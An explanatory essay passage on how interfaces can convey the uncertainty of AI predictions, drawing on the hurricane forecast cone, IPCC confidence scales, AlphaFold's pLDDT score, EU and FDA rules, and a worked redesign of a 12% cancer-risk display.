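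A display could be less useful at work than in the laboratory because people at work often get less feedback. Participants in the experiments by Marusich and Cresswell saw the right answer after every case. A doctor may learn the outcome months later or not at all, and so has much less chance to discover how reliable a figure of 80% is. A hospital could test whether a display helps its own doctors by giving them past cases with known outcomes. The test should include a group that works without the AI, since that group did best in Kim and colleagues' experiment.

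## How can an interface show what the model cannot measure?

A model can't compute the chance that its assumptions are wrong, so an interface has to get any information about that chance from people or records outside the model. Weather forecasters, climate scientists and biologists have each found ways to show part of this uncertainty or to avoid hiding it. Their experience also shows how users misread such displays.

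### Errors taken from the track record

When a hurricane approaches the United States, the National Hurricane Center publishes a map with a cone that starts at the storm and widens over the next five days. The cone shows the probable path of the storm's centre, and its width is based on the Center's past forecast errors. *Definition of the NHC Track Forecast Cone* explains that, for each forecast time from 12 to 120 hours ahead, the Center draws a circle around the forecast position, just large enough to have contained the storm's actual position in two-thirds of its forecasts over five years. The cone encloses these circles. For the Atlantic in 2026, their radius is 25 nautical miles (46 km) at 12 hours, 95 (176 km) at three days and 200 (370 km) at five days.

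This is close to conformal prediction with a target coverage of two-thirds. The errors are distances between forecasts and real storms, so they include any mistake that all the forecasters' computer models share. Disagreement among those models would not reveal such a mistake.

Every Atlantic storm in a season gets the same circles. Henson (2026) points out in *Check out the brand-new hurricane 'cone of uncertainty' graphics arriving this season* that the cone's width doesn't depend on how erratic a particular storm is, so the two-thirds figure is an average over steady and erratic storms. The cone also doesn't show timing errors, since a storm that follows the forecast path a day late can miss its circles yet stay inside the cone.

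An experimental version of the cone treats timing separately. According to the National Weather Service's *Public Information Statement 26-22* (2026), it replaces the circles with ellipses based on errors along and across the track, and raises the target from 67% to 90%. Four or five days ahead, most of the error is in timing, so the new cone is mainly longer and only a little wider. The Weather Service took comments until 30 November 2026.

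Many people misread the cone. Evans, Broad and colleagues surveyed 2,847 Florida residents in 2019 (*An Interdisciplinary Approach to Evaluate Public Comprehension of the "Cone of Uncertainty" Graphic*). They found that 48% believed the cone shows all possible paths of the storm's centre, and 48% believed forecasters expect no damage outside it. These were true-or-false questions, so people who guessed would have done about as badly. Forty-four per cent thought they could read the storm's size from the map. The sample was younger and better educated than Florida as a whole, but more education didn't help, and on some questions better-educated people gave fewer right answers.

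Hurricane Ian showed in 2022 how much these misreadings can matter. Less than 36 hours before landfall, the official track pointed to the Tampa Bay area. Ian came ashore near Fort Myers, towards the right-hand edge of the cone, and its storm surge caused major flooding well outside the cone. The graphic has carried a warning since 2011 that it doesn't represent the storm's size and that dangerous conditions can occur outside it, according to NOAA's *Cone of Uncertainty*. The survey by Evans and colleagues still found misreadings eight years after the warning was added.

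A much wider cone would contain more storm tracks, but Henson notes that it would also put more people inside a cone year after year, perhaps without serious effects each time. They might then stop paying attention.

An AI developer who wants to copy the hurricane cone needs to learn quickly how accurate each prediction was, and its model must change slowly. The National Hurricane Center learns the error of a five-day forecast after five days. Its forecasts improve slowly enough that errors from five years ago are still a reasonable guide, and its 2026 Atlantic cone is about 4–8% smaller than the 2025 one. If a company replaces the model behind its chatbot several times a year, a five-year record would mostly describe models that nobody uses any more.

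### Separate scales for evidence and likelihood

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, uses two scales to express uncertainty. *Likelihood* is the probability of an outcome. For example, "likely" means at least 66%. *Confidence* rates the support for a finding on five levels from "very low" to "very high". Authors choose the level by judging how much good evidence there is and how well it agrees.

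The IPCC's 2021 report used both scales for sea level. With very high greenhouse gas emissions, it put the likely rise by 2100 at 0.63 to 1.01 metres, with medium confidence. It also said, with low confidence, that it could not rule out a rise approaching 2 metres, because scientists poorly understand some ice-sheet processes. With a single range, the report would have had to omit the 2-metre figure or present it with the same confidence as the others.

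Scientists can also correct the stated likelihood. For the temperature projections in its 2013 report, the IPCC took ranges that contained 90% of the climate models' results and labelled them only "likely", meaning they had at least a 66% chance of containing the truth. It lowered the figure because it judged that the models might share errors or leave things out. Experts set this allowance from outside the models, and the report prints it where readers can see it.

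The confidence scale is hard to check. If forecasters call 100 events "likely", we can count how many happen, but "medium confidence" doesn't correspond to any frequency. The IPCC used to define its confidence levels by odds, with "high confidence" meaning about an 8 in 10 chance of being correct, but dropped these definitions in 2010. A reader who needs one probability for a decision also has no rule for combining the two scales.

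A chatbot could easily print two ratings too, one for probability and one for evidence. But if the model generates both, a mistaken assumption can inflate both. The evidence rating adds information only if someone other than the model assigns it, or at least sets the rules for it. One such rule would be to show "limited evidence" for any question on which the developer has fewer than 100 checked answers.

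### A narrow measure under its own name

AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, gives each amino acid in a protein chain a score from 0 to 100, called pLDDT. The display colours the chain by score, using dark blue above 90, light blue from 70 to 90, yellow from 50 to 70 and orange below 50.

The score predicts the result of a specific comparison with a laboratory measurement of the protein. Take one amino acid and its distances to the others within 15 ångströms (1.5 nanometres). Count the share of those distances that the predicted structure gets right to within 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 ångströms, and average the four shares. If 20 of 40 distances pass at 0.5, 30 at 1, 36 at 2 and all 40 at 4, the result is

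(50% + 75% + 90% + 100%) / 4 = 79%

so an accurate pLDDT would be about 79. AlphaFold's developers compared predicted and actual scores for more than 10,000 protein chains and found a correlation of 0.76.

AlphaFold's confidence score is based only on nearby distances, so two parts of a protein can both be dark blue, the color for high confidence, even when AlphaFold has placed them wrongly relative to each other. A separate chart, the *predicted aligned error*, shows the expected error in their relative positions. Neither display shows how a mutation would change the protein, or whether the protein takes a second shape when it binds to a drug. A low score can mean that a region has no fixed shape in nature, in which case there may be no single right structure to predict.

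A careful user can tell from a narrow name what a score measures, but the name doesn't make the score more accurate. pLDDT can still be wrong for proteins unlike those that laboratories have measured. The public AlphaFold database makes the score's meaning less clear by labelling the colours "model confidence", from "very low" to "very high", which encourages users to read the score more broadly.

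Chatbots could follow the same principle. In the earlier Olympics example, Model B gave the same wrong answer ten times out of ten. Displaying "100% confident" would badly mislead users. The label "Gave the same answer 10 times out of 10" would be accurate, though some users would still take it as a sign that the answer is right.

### The tested range

A developer can list the kinds of cases that the tests covered and have the program flag any case outside them. The simplest version checks each input against its range in the test data. If the test patients were aged 30 to 80 and had tumours of 10 to 200 millimetres, the program would flag a patient aged 25. But it would not flag a 32-year-old with a 190-millimetre tumour, even if the test data contained no young patients with large tumours.

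Barreñada and colleagues mention a stricter rule, which withholds a prediction unless its *effective sample size* is at least ten patients. Roughly, this is the number of similar patients whose outcomes would determine the risk equally precisely. If the estimated risk is p and its standard error is s, then

effective sample size = p(1 − p) / s²

A 12% risk estimated from just over ten patients (0.12 × 0.88 / 0.10² = 10.56) has a standard error of 10 percentage points. The rule would allow this estimate even though its 95% range runs from zero to more than 30%, so ten is a lenient minimum.

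The rule also covers only the uncertainty from the size of the training sample, as Barreñada and colleagues acknowledge. In their ovarian cancer study, sampling alone produced a 4-point range, which would correspond to about 1,000 similar patients at a risk of 12%. Such an estimate would easily pass the rule, although the range grew to 39 points when other choices varied too.

Flags can catch only the differences that someone thought to record. If a hospital buys a scanner that measures tumours slightly differently, the program may not flag any of the patients scanned on it. It is therefore safer to state what the developers tested, such as "adults scanned by specialists at two hospitals, 2022–2025", than to list exclusions. A doctor with a new scanner, or with a patient scanned by a trainee, can see that the description doesn't fit, even if nobody foresaw the problem.

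### Rival models and sources to check

An interface can also show estimates from several models that different teams built from different data. For example, a screen might show three models' estimates of a patient's risk as 5%, 12% and 31%. The differences show the effect of the teams' choices, which users can't see from a single model's estimate. Many hurricane maps similarly draw a separate line for each model's forecast track.

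Agreement is harder to interpret, because even models from different families can make many of the same errors. The display can also mislead when the models disagree. Someone whose town lies directly under one line on a hurricane map may feel more threatened than a neighbour between two lines, although their risks are almost the same. A doctor who sees estimates of 5%, 12% and 31% may choose the one that fits a decision they have already made.

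Linked sources let readers check an answer without estimating the chance that it is wrong. If a chatbot states a drug dose and links to the relevant page of the official leaflet, a patient can compare the two in a minute. This works even if the model is confidently wrong, provided that the source is right and the patient opens it. Users often don't open links, and in the medical experiment with highlighted words, people who saw a diagram of the arguments did so less often than people who saw no scores. Adding a confidence display next to the links may therefore reduce checking.

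### No number, or no answer

If a confidence figure is bad enough, users are better off without it. Jiménez and colleagues argue that current estimates of epistemic uncertainty are suitable for high-stakes decisions only if users fully understand their limits and developers acknowledge them. Few patients or doctors will fully understand those limits. Misleading figures can also keep users from benefiting from good advice, as the reversed confidence labels did in the experiment on logic puzzles.

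The Brier score can serve as a minimum test of a system's confidence figures. On questions like those users will ask, the figures should score better than the system's overall accuracy would if it were shown next to every answer. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite failed this test on ConfidenceBench, so the sentence "This model got 55% of our test questions right" would have told its users more than its confidence figures did.

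Without a confidence figure, users judge answers by their wording and length, and in the experiments described earlier they overestimated how often the models were right. Replacing a poor figure with a measured one is therefore better than showing no figure.

Colours might seem a safe compromise between a number and nothing. Markus, Borowski and Isenhardt (2026), in *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Based Decision Support Systems*, asked 104 people to choose replies to ten customer emails from a list that an AI had ranked. One group saw a decimal next to each reply, and the other saw a traffic light. The AI ranked the correct reply second for two of the emails:

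| Wrong reply, ranked first | Correct reply, ranked second | Right choices with decimals | Right choices with traffic lights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.57, yellow | 0.43, yellow | 66% | 88% |
| 0.50, yellow | 0.24, red | 96% | 84% |

When both replies had a yellow light, people seem to have compared the replies themselves instead of picking the higher number. When the right reply had a red light, the colour may have put some people off it. These results show that the cut-offs between colours can change what people choose, but two emails are too few to show which display is better, especially as the emails differed in difficulty.

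A system can also abstain by giving no answer or estimate. If it uses its own confidence to decide when to abstain, confident errors still get through. Abstention can also make the remaining answers look more reliable than they are, because users may assume that the system withholds every doubtful answer. In a hospital, a doctor might even read an empty risk field as low risk. A message such as "No estimate: fewer than ten similar patients in the training data" is harder to misread and gives the doctor a reason to look for other evidence.

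Developers may worry that users will trust a system less if it shows uncertainty, and there is some evidence for this. Markus and colleagues cite a study in which showing high uncertainty significantly reduced users' confidence and trust. In the experiment on medical questions described earlier, first-person hedges made people somewhat less willing to use the system again. But Markus and colleagues also cite research suggesting that people want to know about uncertainty, and in the large rating experiment by Warren and colleagues, trust fell most after confident wrong answers. A developer who hides uncertainty may therefore gain trust at first but lose more later if users discover the errors. Some loss of trust is also desirable when a system is less reliable than its users think.

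### What law and regulators ask for

The European Union's AI Act places most of its disclosure duties on the *providers* of "high-risk" systems, which include many used in medicine, hiring and credit. The information goes mainly to *deployers*, the organisations that use a system, such as hospitals. The European Commission's *Article 13*, in a version that includes the July 2026 amendments, lists what the instructions for use must contain. The provider must state the level of accuracy users can expect, the metrics behind it, and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect it. When appropriate, the instructions must also cover performance for specific groups of people and describe the training and testing data.

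The European Commission's *Article 14* requires the provider to enable the people who oversee a system, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to understand its capacities and limitations, interpret its output correctly and decide to disregard it. They must also be able to stay aware of "automation bias", the tendency to rely on a system automatically or too much.

Neither article requires a confidence figure next to each output. They call for something closer to the track record and the tested range, which is sensible because a provider can measure those. But a hospital could keep the instructions in a file that the doctor reading the score never opens. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 74* reproduces one of the act's explanatory passages, which urges providers to present performance information clearly and without misleading statements.

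These duties don't apply yet because the amending regulation, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in an annex to the act. National Law Review gives employment, education and credit assessment as examples. For AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028. One reason for the delay is that the European standards bodies missed their deadlines. By October 2026 they had published only one of the standards meant to explain how to comply, and it covers quality management.

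In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical software as a device unless it meets certain conditions, one of which is that doctors can review the basis of a recommendation for themselves. The FDA explained the conditions in *Clinical Decision Support Software*, issued in January 2026. The law firm Frier Levitt reports that the FDA recommends identifying the intended use, patient population and required inputs, and describing in plain language how the developer built and validated the algorithm. Another firm, Katten, adds that the software should give doctors relevant information about the patient and show what is known and unknown. Developers who want to avoid device regulation therefore have a commercial reason to state what information their software lacks.

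The FDA has been developing separate guidance for AI that does count as a medical device. Hogan Lovells' *AI as health care* summarises the FDA's expectations, which include validation on representative groups of patients and monitoring after release to detect changes in performance. The FDA listed the final version among its second-tier topics for 2026. In August, the agency also asked for comments on how to regulate devices that use generative AI, the technology behind chatbots. In October, Taylor (2026) reported in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that guidance on AI was among the agency's priorities for the 2027 fiscal year.

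### A risk score of 12%, redesigned

Suppose a hospital uses a program that estimates the risk that an ovarian tumour is cancer, and the screen shows "Risk: 12%". Doctors there refer patients to a cancer surgeon at 10% or above. The patient is pregnant. With invented numbers, the hospital could replace the single figure with three lines:

| On the screen | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Model's estimate: 12% | The program |
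| Of 200 patients here with estimates of 10–15%, 34 had cancer (17%). For 60 more, the result is unknown. | The hospital's records |
| Tested on adults scanned by specialists at two hospitals, 2022–2025. Never tested in pregnancy. This patient is pregnant. | The developer's test report and the patient's file |

The second line works like the hurricane cone. It includes every kind of error that affected those 200 patients. Because only 34 of them had cancer, the true rate for such patients could be from about 12% to 23%, with 95% confidence. The 60 missing results matter even more. If none of those patients had cancer, the rate among all 260 would be 13%, and if all of them did, it would be 36%. All of these figures are above the 10% threshold, so the uncertainty wouldn't change the decision to refer a patient like those in the record, though it could if the threshold were 15%.

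The hospital also has to decide what "like those in the record" means. The 200 patients had similar estimates but may have differed in age and tumour size. If only 20 of them closely resembled this patient and 3 of those had cancer, the rate would be 15%, with a 95% range of about 5% to 36%. A closely matched group is more relevant to the patient, but it is smaller, so its rate is less precise. The screen should show which group it uses, so that a doctor doesn't mistake the group's rate for a measurement of this patient's own risk.

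The third line has no percentage because nobody has measured one. The developer could assume a 5% chance that the model fails in pregnancy, choose a fallback risk and show a corrected figure, but users would probably mistake it for a measurement. Pregnancy can change both the blood tests and the scan that the model relies on, so a doctor who reads this line might give the 12% less weight and ask a specialist to look at the scan directly.

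Three lines take longer to read than one number, and some doctors will look only at the 12%. The hospital could put the record first, or show the third line in full only when the patient falls outside the tested range, so that doctors don't learn to ignore it. It should try these versions on past cases before choosing one. The hospital would have to follow up pregnant patients until it knew their results before it could replace the words "never tested in pregnancy". After the first 30, the screen could show how many had cancer, with a very wide uncertainty range.
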